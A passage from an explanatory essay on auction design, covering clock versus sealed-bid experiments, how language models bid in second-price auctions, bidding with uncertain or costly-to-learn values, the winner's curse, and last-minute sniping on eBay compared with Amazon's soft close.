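To test the theory, Li recruited 144 students at Ohio State University and put them in groups of four. Eighteen groups played ten rounds of the sealed auction, and the other eighteen played ten rounds of the clock auction. The 1987 experiment had compared only two groups with two others. Each student's value was the sum of an amount between $10 and $110 that was the same for everyone in the group and an individual amount between $0 and $20. Students knew only their own total.

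The clock auctions were 31 percentage points more likely to end within $2 of the price that truthful bidding would have produced. But people might simply be more familiar with ascending auctions. So each group then played ten rounds of a variant they were unlikely to have seen before, in which the highest bidder had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 and pay that amount on top. There the gap was 28 points. The table shows how far the second-highest bid was from the second-highest value, on average:

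| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar variant | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar variant | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

If everyone had bid truthfully, the winner of a standard auction would have earned about $4 on average. Even the later errors in the sealed auctions were larger than that.

In Li's last test, four people took cash prizes in order of priority, without bidding. In one version they submitted a ranking of the prizes beforehand, and in the other each person chose from what was left when their turn came. Putting larger prizes first is dominant in both versions but obviously dominant only when people choose in turn, and subjects got it right significantly more often in that version. This is further evidence that joy of winning is not the full explanation, because there was no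 auction to win.

But obviousness in Li's sense doesn't explain all of the clock's advantage. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares several earlier experiments with people on a common scale, the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. The figures are rough because the bids were reconstructed from published summaries. People's errors are 9.3 percent with sealed bids, 5.8 percent with a clock that hides when rivals drop out, and 3.5 percent with one that shows it. Both clocks are obviously strategy-proof, and a bidder with a private value learns nothing useful from a rival's exit, so the theory doesn't explain why showing exits reduces errors further. People also bid more truthfully in a sealed auction that the experimenter presents as a clock, with each bid serving as an automatic exit price. That auction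 is not obviously strategy-proof, so some of the benefit must come from the presentation.

### Language models as bidders

A programmer can make software bid truthfully with one line of code. Testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots, is more interesting because they receive the rules in words, as human subjects do.

Shah and colleagues tested five models in auctions where three copies of the same model bid against each other. In the basic version, each bidder received a value between $0 and $49 and was told to maximise expected profit, then wrote a short plan and a bid. The table uses the same measure of error as before. In the first-price auctions, the correct bid is the equilibrium bid, two-thirds of value with three bidders. For the models, the last column leaves out bids within 2 percent of value.

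| Bidders | Error, first-price | Error, second-price | Direction of second-price errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed) | 24.8% | 5.6% | about 92% too high |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 81% too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | about two-thirds too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | all too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | only one error |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 94% too low |

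GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all made much smaller errors under second-price rules than under first-price rules, as people do. But most of the models that made errors bid too low, which would cost the seller money, whereas human overbidding raises the price. Showing the models the results of earlier auctions made no meaningful difference.

The models also bid more truthfully with a clock. In auctions where values tended to be high or low together, GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7 percent with sealed bids to 0.8 percent with a clock that showed when rivals dropped out, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 9.6 to 5.7 percent. Merely describing the sealed auction as a clock roughly halved GPT-4o's error but nearly doubled that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been the most truthful of the three.

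Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found a similar pattern with a clock that hid rivals' exits. Sealed bids by the model Gemma 3 27B averaged $5.30 below value, and with the clock the gap was 30 cents. GPT-4o's gap fell from $3.30 to 50 cents. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sealed bids averaged 50 cents below value, although it had mostly overbid in the other experiment. The direction of a model's errors may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

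The wording of the instructions also mattered. A prompt that laid out the possible outcomes case by case, and so did some of the contingent reasoning for the model, roughly halved the deviations from truthful bidding. A reminder that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, also helped. Prompts to consider what other bidders might do or believe made play worse overall, which fits Vickrey's point that bidders in this auction don't need to study one another. The helpful prompts did not bring matching gains in the understanding shown in the models' written plans, so a model's explanation is a poor guide to whether it will bid well.

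Most of these errors come from older or smaller models. GPT-5-mini, an August 2025 model that uses extra computation to reason before it answers, bid almost exactly its value. In the clock auctions, it output the dominant strategy instead of completing the step-by-step procedure, so there were no bids to measure. Auction textbooks teach this strategy, so the answer may come from its training data rather than from reasoning. Zhu and colleagues note that more capable models already bid close to truthfully, which leaves little for a better interface to improve.

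Two models from the same company can differ greatly in how truthfully they bid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two of Meta's Llama models in 30 runs each under the same strategy-proof rules. The winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30 runs with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whose bids ranged from 75 to 100. The outcome was efficient in every run with both models, so the smaller model's errors never changed who got the item. In an initial run, Llama 4 Scout had looked less truthful than it was because the software collecting the bids took the first number in each answer instead of the last.

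## Bidders who are unsure what the item is worth

The subjects in these experiments knew to the cent what winning was worth to them. People who bid for a used car, a company or drilling rights have to work from an estimate. How much this matters depends on whether they could improve the estimate before bidding and whether their rivals know something that would change it.

### An uncertain value with nothing more to learn

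Suppose you are bidding for a spare part for an old machine. The part is worth $100 to you if it fits and nothing if it doesn't. Both are equally likely, and you can't check before the sale. Nobody else owns a machine like yours, so your rivals know nothing that would help you, and your value is private even though you don't know what it is.

You should bid $50, your average value. If the highest rival bid is r, winning gains you $50 − r on average, so the original proof works with the average value in place of v. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2007), in *Valuation Uncertainty and Imperfect Introspection in Second-Price Auctions*, prove that this holds for any bidder who is indifferent to risk and has a private value that is independent of the others'. The proof needs one more fact, which is that winning tells you nothing about the item. You win because your rivals bid less than $50, and that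 has no bearing on whether the part fits your machine. (A value that drifts while the auction is running is a different problem.)

A bidder who dislikes risk should bid less than the average value, but still doesn't need to think about rivals. Say you have $100 and your satisfaction rises with the square root of your wealth. If you buy the part for $43.75, you end up with either $56.25 or $156.25, whose square roots are 7.5 and 12.5. These average 10, which is also the square root of your original $100. You wouldn't care whether you won at that price, so your best bid is $43.75.

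The argument depends on the bidder being able to put odds on the possible values. Someone who knows only that an item is worth between $40 and $60, and not which amounts are likelier, can't rank a bid of $45 against one of $55. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2015), in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, studied it in Vickrey auctions of several identical items and found that bidders no longer have a dominant strategy. But they also proved that as long as bidders avoid strategies that are clearly worse than another, the auction's worst-case total value is close to the best that any auction could guarantee.

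### Paying to find out

Now suppose a mechanic offers to tell you before the sale, for $10, whether the part fits. If it fits, you bid $100, and if it doesn't, you bid nothing. Your average gain is half of $100 − r, minus the $10 fee, which comes to $40 − r/2. Without the mechanic, you bid $50 and gain $50 − r on average if r is below $50, and nothing otherwise.

| Highest rival bid | Average gain without inspecting | Average gain with inspection |
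|---|---|---|
| $10 | $40 | $35 |
| $20 | $30 | $30 |
| $40 | $10 | $20 |
| $60 | $0 | $10 |
| $80 | $0 | $0 |
| $90 | $0 | −$5 |

Hiring the mechanic pays only if the highest rival bid is between $20 and $80. Below $20, the part is cheap enough to buy and take the risk. Above $80, you have too little to gain even if it fits. Once you have decided whether to hire the mechanic, your best bid is the same whatever your rivals bid, but to make that decision you have to guess what they will bid.

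Whether the mechanic is worth hiring also depends on the number of rivals. Suppose each rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Against one rival, your average profit is $15 with the mechanic and $12.50 without. Against four, you break even on average with the mechanic and make about 63 cents without.

Thompson and Leyton-Brown worked out what happens when two bidders are both in this position. With the numbers used here:

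- If neither inspects, both bid $50, the winner pays $50, and neither gains anything on average.
- If one inspects, that bidder averages $15 after paying the fee. The other averages $25, because they get the item for nothing whenever the inspection turns out badly.
- If both inspect, each averages $15.

So inspection is worth the fee, but each bidder would rather the other paid it. In equilibrium, either one bidder inspects and the other doesn't, or each inspects with a probability of 60 percent. When they randomise, sometimes both pay the fee and sometimes neither does. The seller receives $50 if neither inspects and an average of $25 if at least one does, so with two bidders the seller would prefer that neither inspected.

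Adding bidders doesn't lead to much more inspection, because each extra informed bidder makes it less likely that the next one would win at a good price. With a $10 fee, at most two bidders inspect in any equilibrium where bidders don't randomise, however many take part, and the rest bid $50. Even with a 10-cent fee, at most eight inspect.

### Inspecting while the price rises

In an ascending auction, you can put off deciding whether to call the mechanic. Suppose you have one rival and the mechanic can answer immediately. If your rival drops out before the price reaches $20, you take the part uninspected, which the table shows is the better choice at those prices. If your rival is still in at $20, you call the mechanic and, depending on the answer, either stay in up to $100 or leave. If the rival's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, your average gain rises from $15 to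 $16, because you no longer pay the fee when the rival drops out before $20.

Rasmusen (2006), in *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty over One's Own Private Value in Auctions*, calls this value discovery and derives the price at which to inspect. Waiting a little longer saves you the fee only if your rival drops out in the meantime, and then you have bought the item without inspecting it. The best time to inspect is therefore when the average loss that inspection could prevent reaches the fee. In the example, the part is useless half the time, so this loss is half the price and reaches the $10 fee when the price reaches $20.

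Rasmusen points out that this threshold doesn't depend on how many rivals there are or what their values are likely to be. That is true if you are going to inspect sooner or later. But if you think your rival will probably go beyond $80, you do better to skip the mechanic and drop out at $50, so even when you can watch the price rise, you still have to guess how high your rival will go.

The advantage is greater when there are several rivals and you can see them leave. Against four rivals in a sealed auction, the mechanic was not worth hiring. In an ascending auction, you can wait until only one rival is left. You risk nothing by waiting, even when the price is above $50, because you can't win while two others are still bidding. Once only one rival is left, you call the mechanic if the price is between $20 and $60. If it is lower, you wait until it reaches $20 before calling. If two or more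 rivals are still bidding at $60, you leave. When the rivals know their values and those values are equally likely to be anything up to $100, this plan earns about $2.08 on average, more than three times what the best sealed bid earns.

*Auctions and Information Acquisition* (Compte and Jehiel, 2005) shows that this can benefit the seller too. In its model, some bidders know their private values and others can pay to learn them. When a sealed second-price auction has enough bidders, nobody pays, because the chance of winning at a worthwhile price is too small. The uninformed bidders bid their average value instead. In an ascending auction, there is always some chance that most rivals will drop out, so uninformed bidders sometimes pay to learn their values, however many bidders there are. They also stay in beyond their average value to see whether rivals drop out. Both effects raise the price,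 and with enough bidders the ascending auction brings in more revenue than the sealed one.

The gain may be modest. Compte and Jehiel give an example with values spread evenly up to $100, an inspection cost of $2.50 and five informed bidders. Uninformed bidders stay in until the price reaches at least $55, which is 10 percent above their average value. If there are many uninformed bidders, this waiting alone raises revenue by at least 2.8 percent.

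All of this requires bidders to see one another leave. If the auctioneer hides exits, bidders learn only bad news from a rising price, and with enough bidders there is an equilibrium in which nobody inspects. A seller can also replace the continuously rising price with one round of sealed bids, give the top two bidders time to investigate, and then have them bid again, starting from the third-highest first-round bid. Compte and Jehiel suggest that this is one reason complicated assets often sell in several rounds.

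Bidders can also try to influence whether a rival inspects the item. Rasmusen (2002), a handout with the same title as the later paper, gives an example. One bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and finding it out takes five minutes and costs $5. This bidder has left a maximum of $50 with an auction site and doesn't expect competition. A second bidder values the item at $60. If the second bidder bids $60 early, the first notices, pays to inspect, and 40 percent of the time discovers a value above $60 and wins. Bidding early gives the second bidder an average surplus of $6. By waiting until the last five minutes before a fixed deadline, the second bidder leaves no time for an inspection, wins at $50, and has a surplus of $10.

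A bidder with a low value has the opposite interest. Someone who values the item at $40 will lose to an uninformed bid of $50, so they want the other bidder to inspect the item, hoping the result is disappointing. In Rasmusen's model, such bidders therefore bid early to make a rival think harder about what the item is worth.

### If you have to inspect before buying

So far, you could buy the part without inspecting it. A company that buys a start-up often has to investigate it first, and press reports put the cost at 20 to 40 percent of the deal's size. In *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) argue that a descending auction works better in this situation.

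In the spare-part example, a $10 inspection is worthwhile if you can be sure of buying at $80 or less, since a 50% chance of gaining $20 covers the fee. A descending auction gives you that assurance, because you can wait until the price has fallen to $80 or lower before you inspect, then take the part at once if it fits. In a sealed or ascending auction, you might pay for the inspection, find that the part fits, and then be outbid.

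Kleinberg and colleagues use an extreme case to show how much this can matter. Each of a very large number of bidders has a tiny chance of valuing the item enormously, and otherwise has no use for it. It is efficient for them to inspect the item one at a time until somebody finds a use for it. If they have to decide simultaneously, either too many pay for inspections or too few do, and almost all the potential gain disappears. The losses are much smaller in the researchers' simulations of start-up acquisitions and American timber sales, where the standard formats typically waste a few percent of the potential gain. The descending auction usually wastes well under 1 percent, but it brings back the guessing problem of the first-price auction.

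### Studying rivals again

When it costs money to learn your own value, you may have a reason to study your rivals after all, and to do so before you study the item. Suppose your only rival will bid either $50 or $90 for the spare part, with equal probability. Hiring the mechanic gains you $15 on average in the first case and loses you $5 in the second, for an overall average of $5. If you could find out the rival's bid for $1, you would hire the mechanic only in the first case and average $6.50 after paying the $1.

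In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm study software bidders that must compute what an item is worth. A haulage firm bidding for a delivery contract, for example, has to work out its best routes with and without the extra job, and both are hard to compute. If each step of computation costs money and its result is uncertain, then in some equilibria of the second-price auction bidders do part of their computing on a rival's value. This can happen even in an ascending auction, where bidders learn about one another without paying for it. Finding out early that a rival can't be beaten may be cheaper than finishing the computation of one's own value. If computation is free but time is limited, bidders for a single item in either format use all their computing time on their own values.

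This problem is hard to remove by changing the auction's rules. Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* considers every auction in which bidders only report values or respond to prices, and in which each bidder has some influence on the result. None of these auctions can guarantee, in all circumstances, both that bidders don't try to work out their rivals' values and that they never report a value the others would know to be false. Gleyze and Pernoud's *Informationally Simple Incentives* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for economic mechanisms in general. Apart from special cases, a mechanism must meet a certain condition to give people no reason to learn about others' preferences, and most useful mechanisms don't meet it.

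The outlook is slightly better if bidders can investigate only their own values. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, show that one kind of sale then always has a dominant strategy. The seller approaches the bidders one at a time and offers each a fixed price to take or leave. If you are offered the spare part at $15, you buy it. At $50 you call the mechanic first, and at $90 you refuse. You can ignore what the other bidders do because your price is already set. They also prove that in some settings no other kind of auction has a dominant strategy, at least if the rules involve no randomness and losers pay nothing. The drawback is that the item can go to an early bidder even if a later one would have valued it more.

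### The winner's curse

In an auction for drilling rights, unlike in the earlier examples, you can learn something from a rival's bid about what the item is worth. Suppose you and one rival are bidding for an oil tract, and each of you has surveyed a different half. Your half contains oil worth x million dollars and your rival's half contains y million dollars' worth, so the tract is worth x + y million dollars to either of you. Both x and y are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Economists call x and y the bidders' signals.

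Your survey shows that x is 30. Since y averages 50, your best estimate of the tract's value is 80. If this were a private value, bidding 80 would be best, but here that is too much.

Suppose your rival bids 2y, twice their signal. A bid of 80 wins whenever y is below 40. You pay 2y for a tract worth 30 + y, which leaves a surplus of 30 − y, so you lose money whenever y is between 30 and 40. If y is 36, you pay 72 for a tract worth 66. A bid of 60 wins only when y is below 30, and those are exactly the cases in which you gain. The bid of 60 earns 4.5 on average, compared with 4 for the bid of 80.

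The estimate of 80 didn't account for what you learn by winning. If you bid 60 and win, y must be below 30, so it averages 15 and the tract averages 45. Bidders who overlook this tend to pay too much, because they win mostly when their rivals have seen something discouraging. This tendency is called the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971 to explain why oil companies had earned so little from their leases in the Gulf of Mexico.

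The curse can be much worse when everyone overlooks it. If both bidders add 50 to their own signal, then whenever you win with a signal of 30, you pay y + 50 for a tract worth y + 30 and lose 20.

### The equilibrium bid

Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, found the equilibrium for a broad class of auctions like this one. In a second-price auction, each bidder bids

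the expected value of the item, given their own signal and assuming that the highest rival signal is exactly the same.

Assuming that the highest rival signal equals yours makes sense even though the signals almost never match. A small change in your bid matters only when your bid is almost level with the highest rival bid, and if everyone uses the same rule, level bids mean equal signals. Your best bid is therefore the amount at which you would just break even if you won such a tie. If there are two bidders and the tract is worth the sum of their signals, you bid twice your signal, so a signal of 30 leads to a bid of 60.

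The gap between the naive estimate and the right bid is wider when three bidders have each surveyed a third of the tract. If your signal is 30, the naive estimate is 30 + 50 + 50 = 130. Under Milgrom and Weber's rule, you assume that the stronger rival's signal is also 30 and that the weaker rival's is below 30, averaging 15. So you bid 30 + 30 + 15 = 75.

Even this bid can lose money. Suppose the other two signals are 29 and 0. The stronger rival bids 72.5, so you win and pay 72.5 for a tract worth 59. In an ascending auction, the rival with a signal of 0 would drop out immediately, and you and the remaining rival would infer that signal. You would then bid up to 60, your rival would stop at 58, and you would win the tract for 58. An expert also has a reason to bid late, because others may learn from the bid.

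Milgrom and Weber showed that when bidders' signals tend to be high or low together, the ascending auction earns the seller at least as much on average as the sealed second-price auction, which earns at least as much as the first-price auction. The format may also affect what bidders research. *Information Acquisition in Auctions* (2009) found that when rivals can see whether a bidder has done research, a sealed second-price auction may encourage more research than an ascending one into the part of the value that all bidders share, and less into the private part.

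### Why this is not a dominant strategy

Bidding twice your signal is the best response to a rival who does the same. Against other rivals, it can be badly wrong. The table shows the best bid for someone with a signal of 30 in the two-bidder auction:

| A rival with signal y bids | Your surplus if you win | Your best bid |
|---|---|---|
| 2y | 30 − y | 60 |
| y + 50 | −20 | 50 or less, so that you never win |
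| y | 30 | 100 or more, so that you always win |

The original proof fails here because the rival's bid carries information about your value, and what you can infer from it depends on how the rival bids. A bid of 60 could mean y is 30, 10 or 60. Truthful bidding isn't well defined in this auction, since you can't say what the tract is worth to you without knowing what your rival knows.

Expecting your rival to play an equilibrium doesn't tell you what to bid either, because there are many equilibria. In one of them, you bid ten times your signal and your rival bids only ten-ninths of theirs. Your rival is cautious because beating your aggressive bid would usually mean overpaying, and you can be aggressive because beating such a cautious bid is usually a bargain. The average price falls from about 67 in the symmetric equilibrium to about 53. Such lopsided equilibria are harder to dismiss than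 the ones with private values, because with a common value nobody has a safe truthful bid.

### What better rules can recover

In the oil example, who wins doesn't affect efficiency, since the tract is worth the same to both bidders. Often, though, an item's value to a bidder is partly private and partly depends on what others know. An ordinary second-price auction can then give the item to someone other than the bidder who values it most.

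Suppose there are three bidders, A, B and C. A values the item at 50 plus half of what it is worth to C, who is an expert. B values it at 60. If C's value is 0, A's value is 50 and B should win. If C's value is 40, A's value is 70 and A should win. But A has to bid without knowing C's value, and no single bid gives the right result in both cases.

In *Efficient Auctions* (2000), Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin solved this problem by letting each bid depend on the other bidders' values. In their generalised Vickrey auction, A submits the formula "50 plus half of C's value" instead of a number. The auctioneer finds the values that are consistent with all the bids and gives the item to the bidder with the highest value. The winner pays the lowest value at which they would still have won. If C's value is 40, A wins with a value of 70 and pays 60.

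This gives the item to the right bidder if two conditions hold. Each bidder's private information must be reducible to a single number, and that information must affect the bidder's own value more than it affects anyone else's. The seller doesn't need to know how the values depend on one another, but the bidders do. Under these conditions, if everyone bids honestly, nobody would regret their bid after learning everything the others knew. Honesty is still not a dominant strategy. If C's true value is 0 but C bids 40, A pays 60 for something worth 50, and C loses nothing by lying.

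The single-number requirement is the more serious limitation. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2001) that, except in special cases, no auction can always give the item to the bidder who values it most when bidders have several independent pieces of information.

To see why, suppose that an oil company, A, knows both the value of the oil in a tract and how much its own equipment would save on drilling. A values the tract at the sum of the two, and a rival, B, values it at the value of the oil plus 30. If the oil is worth 10 and A's equipment saves 50, A values the tract at 60 and B values it at 40, so A should win. If the oil is worth 50 and the equipment saves 10, A still values the tract at 60 but B values it at 80, so B should win. A would pay at most 60 in either case, so it has no reason to behave differently under any auction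 format, including the second-price auction. The auctioneer therefore can't find out which case it is by offering A different prices.

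## Fixed deadlines and bids that may arrive too late

Even a bidder who knows their private value exactly may have no dominant strategy if the auction runs for several days. The proof for the sealed auction assumed that everyone bids once, nobody can respond to another bid, and every bid arrives. All three assumptions can fail on auction sites such as eBay.

### How proxy bidding works

On eBay you enter the most you are willing to pay, called a proxy bid, and the site bids for you, going only as high as it needs to. Suppose the bidding opens at $1 and rises in steps of $1, and you enter $10. The site shows a price of $1. If somebody else enters $5, the price goes up to $6 and you still lead. If a third person enters $12, they take the lead at $11. The leader is the person with the highest maximum, and the price is one step above the second-highest, unless that would exceed the leader's own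 maximum. If the top two are $10 and $9.50, the winner pays $10. Other bidders can see the current price but not the leader's maximum.

eBay's auction would be a second-price auction, give or take one bid increment, if all the bidders entered their values once and left. At the end of the 1990s, eBay therefore advised bidders to enter their maximum early and let the proxy system bid for them. A bidder who lost would have nothing to regret, because somebody else was willing to pay more. Sellers also urged people to bid early, because they kept hearing from bidders who had tried to place a bid at the last minute and failed.

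Many bidders ignored the advice. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, Roth and Ockenfels describe chat rooms where people traded tips on sniping (bidding in the last moments before the deadline) and companies that sold software for it. One such service, eSnipe, reported that 4.5 percent of its late bids in September 2000 failed to get through.

Sniping relies on a hard close, where the auction ends at a fixed time. eBay's auctions worked that way. Amazon, which also ran auctions at the time, used a soft close, where any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

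### Why no strategy is dominant

*Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2006) models eBay's rules. In the model, a bid made before the last moment is certain to arrive, and the other bidders have time to respond to it. At the last moment, each bidder can send one more bid without seeing what the others are sending, and that bid arrives with probability p, which is less than 1.

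Say your value is $10, the bidding opens at $1 and rises in steps of $1, and nine out of ten last-moment bids arrive. The table shows your average surplus against three different rivals:

| Your rival | You bid $10 early | You bid $10 at the last moment |
|---|---|---|
| Opens at $1, and bids more than $11 if anyone takes the lead | $0 | $7.20 |
| Never bids | $9 | $8.10 |
| Opens at $1, and never bids again | $8 | $7.20 |

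The first rival bids against you only if you bid early, and you can't profitably beat its response. If you snipe, the rival has no time to respond, so nine times out of ten you win at $2 and gain $8. Against the second rival, waiting only adds the risk that your bid won't arrive.

Ockenfels and Roth use the first two rivals to prove that no strategy is dominant for a bidder whose value is more than one step above the opening price. However, you could tell these two apart by waiting to see whether the rival opens, and then choose the right response. Waiting doesn't help you tell the first rival from the third, because they behave identically until you bid, yet you should snipe against one and bid early against the other.

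Truthful bidding is not quite dominant, even at the last moment. If your rival's final bid is $5 and the bid increment is $1, your $10 bid wins at $6, while a bid of $5.01 would have won at $5.01. But you can never save more than one increment this way, so entering your value in a last-moment bid is still close to optimal. The theorem instead undermines the advice about when to bid.

### An equilibrium in which everyone snipes

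Sniping can also be an equilibrium among bidders who all understand the rules. Suppose two bidders each value the item at $10 and know the other's value. If they follow eBay's advice, the price goes to $10 and neither gains anything.

Now suppose each plans to wait until the last moment and then bid $10, but to bid $10 immediately if the other one bids early. Three things can happen:

- Both bids arrive (81 percent of the time). The price is $10 and nobody gains.
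- Only one arrives (18 percent). The winner pays the opening price of $1 and gains $9.
- Neither arrives (1 percent), and the item goes unsold.

Each bidder is the only one whose bid arrives 9 percent of the time, for an average surplus of 81 cents. In general, the average surplus is p(1−p) times the difference between the value and the opening price. Neither bidder can do better by bidding early, because the other would respond at once and the surplus would drop to zero. The threat to respond is credible, since bidding $10 early is a best reply to someone who is doing the same.

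The seller's average revenue falls from $10 to $8.28. The two bidders together gain $1.62 of the $1.72 difference, and the other 10 cents is lost because the item sometimes goes unsold. Each bidder is worse off if their own bid fails but better off if the other's does. Here the benefit is larger, because neither bidder earns any surplus when both bids arrive. Roth and Ockenfels call this implicit collusion against the seller. The bidders don't need to communicate, but they would earn nothing again if every late bid arrived.

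The bidders don't need to have the same value. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, work through a case in which two private values lie anywhere between $6 and $10, the opening price is $1 and 80 percent of late bids arrive. To keep the arithmetic simple, they ignore the bidding step. The hardest bidder to persuade is someone with a value of $10 whose rival's value is $6:

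- If both bid early, the $10 bidder wins at $6 and gains $4.
- If both snipe, the $10 bidder gains $9 when only their own bid arrives (16 percent of the time) and $4 when both arrive (64 percent). This also averages $4.

The $6 bidder gains 80 cents on average from sniping and nothing from bidding early. So in the worst case the stronger bidder earns the same by sniping as by bidding early, and with any other pair of values both bidders earn more by sniping. If the values could be further apart, the stronger bidder might do better by bidding early. Against a rival with a value of $3, the $10 bidder would earn $7 by bidding early and only $5.92 on average if both sniped. The equilibrium also requires a final moment that everyone can count on, and critics have argued that it breaks down if chances to bid come at random.

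### Incremental bidders and experts

A simpler reason to snipe is that other bidders don't use the proxy system as eBay intends. Many treat the auction like an ordinary ascending one. They enter a low bid and raise it only when somebody else takes the lead, until the price reaches their value. Ockenfels and Roth call this incremental bidding.

Suppose such a bidder has opened at $1 and values the item at $12. If you bid your $10 early, they keep raising their bid and you lose. If you snipe, you win at $2 nine times out of ten, for an average surplus of $7.20, even though the item is worth more to the other bidder. Sniping is also better when their value is only $6. An early bid would then win at about $6 and gain you about $4, while sniping would still gain you $7.20 on average. Sniping also protects you against a dishonest seller who places false bids to push the price up towards your maximum.

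Incremental bidding is common. Ockenfels and Roth found that 38 percent of the 1,339 bidders in 308 eBay auctions that ended in October 2000 raised their bid at least once. These bidders tended to be less experienced. They also raised their bids more often when others in the same auction were doing so, as you would expect if they were in bidding wars.

Experts have another reason to wait, because other bidders can infer from a known expert's early bid that the item is good. Ockenfels and Roth model this with a dealer, who can recognise a genuine antique, and a collector, who can't. Suppose a genuine piece is worth $100 to the collector and $80 to the dealer, a fake is worth nothing to either, and the bidding opens at $20. If the dealer bids early, the collector concludes that the piece is genuine and outbids the dealer. So the dealer waits until the last moment and bids only on genuine pieces.

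The collector could bid $100 without waiting for the dealer, but risks losing money if fakes are common. Suppose three pieces in four are fake and nine out of ten late bids arrive. The dealer never bids on a fake, so the collector wins every one and loses $20 each time. On a genuine piece, the collector pays about $80 if the dealer's bid arrives and $20 if it doesn't, for an average gain of about $26. The collector would therefore lose about $8.50 per piece on average, and so stays out. The dealer then gets nine out of ten genuine pieces for $20. The winner's curse again deters the less-informed bidder, and the deadline lets the better-informed one profit from it.

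Unlike the collusive equilibrium, this motive for bidding late remains even if every late bid arrives, because the dealer still can't win a genuine piece by bidding early.

### Bid timing on eBay and Amazon

Some reasons for bidding late are not strategic. People procrastinate, search pages put the auctions closest to ending at the top, and a bidder may want to stay free to bid in another auction of the same item. These reasons should apply equally on eBay and Amazon. The strategic reasons depend on eBay's fixed deadline, so if they matter, late bidding should be more common on eBay.

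Roth and Ockenfels compared 480 auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000, with 2,279 bidders in all. They took 120 auctions of computers and 120 of antiques from each site. Because a late bid on Amazon moved the deadline, they timed each Amazon bid against the deadline that would have applied without that bid and any after it. The table shows how often an auction's last bid came within a given time of the deadline:

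| Time before the deadline | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Last hour | 68% | 23% |
| Last 10 minutes | 55% | 11% |
| Last 5 minutes | 50% | 3% |
| Last minute | 37% | 0.4% |
| Last 10 seconds | 12% | 0% |

Bidders with more experience bid later on eBay and earlier on Amazon, though the Amazon result is statistically weaker. Roth and Ockenfels measured experience by the number of ratings a bidder had received from trading partners. Differences in who uses each site do not easily explain these opposite effects. If eBay simply attracted more experienced bidders, experience should still shift the timing of bids in the same direction on both sites.

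The expert motive predicts more late bidding for antiques, which take knowledge to appraise, than for computers, most of which were new and had a known retail price. On eBay, 59 percent of antiques auctions and 40 percent of computer auctions had their last bid in the final five minutes. On Amazon, the figure was about 3 percent for both. But the 308 later eBay auctions showed no significant difference between antiques and computers. Ockenfels and Roth suggest that dealers may have moved to a new section of eBay for art and collectibles, but they didn't test this. The evidence for the expert motive is weaker than the evidence that the ending rule matters.

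They also sent a questionnaire to 368 people who had bid on eBay in the last minute of an auction, and 73 replied. Of these, 91 percent said they usually planned from early on to bid late, and most of them said they wanted to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. About 10 percent, mostly experienced antiques bidders, said they didn't want to share what they knew. Fewer than 10 percent seemed unaware of how proxy bidding works.

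Sixty-three of the 73 respondents had at least once started a bid and seen the auction close before it went through. The typical respondent put the risk of this at 10 percent, and the chance that something would come up and keep them away from the computer at another 10 percent. These figures are rough because only one in five people answered the survey, and everyone contacted had succeeded in sniping at least once.

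### The same rules in the laboratory

eBay was also a much bigger market than Amazon, and buyers and sellers chose which site to use. Ariely and colleagues removed these differences by assigning people at random to different ending rules. They paired up 180 participants in a series of auctions, two bidders at a time. Each bidder received a private value between $6 and $10, and the bidding opened at $1 and rose in steps of 25 cents.

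The auctions had an early stage, which went on for as long as anyone kept bidding, and then a late stage with one last chance to bid. There were four versions:

- **Soft close:** 80 percent of late bids arrived, and any that did restarted the early stage.
- **Risky hard close:** 80 percent of late bids arrived, and the auction then ended.
- **Safe hard close:** every late bid arrived, and the auction then ended.
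- **Sealed bids:** there was no early stage, so each bidder bid once.

In all three versions with two stages, about 40 percent of bidders placed a late bid in their first auction. Their behaviour then diverged:

| Version | Bidders who bid late in the 18th auction | Price after the early stage, as a share of the final price, once bidders had experience |
|---|---|---|
| Soft close | about 10% | more than 90% |
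| Risky hard close | about 50% | about 70% |
| Safe hard close | about 80% | less than 50% |

So the ending rule alone can produce the difference between eBay and Amazon, even when every bidder knows their own value and can learn nothing from others' bids. With a hard close, early-stage prices also became a poor guide to the final price, because most serious bidding came at the end.

Comparing the two hard closes helps to separate the motives for sniping. Bidders who snipe to collude should do it more when bids can go missing, because their profit comes from the lost bids, while those who snipe to surprise incremental bidders should do it more when every bid arrives. Late bidding was more common with the hard close where every bid arrived, so most of it was probably a response to incremental bidders.

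The soft close brought in the most revenue and gave the item to the higher-value bidder most often, and the sealed auction did worst on both counts. The differences were small and only borderline significant. In the second half of the session, the higher-value bidder won 98 percent of the time with the safe hard close, where median revenue was $6.73, and 88 percent of the time with the risky one, where it was $6.62.

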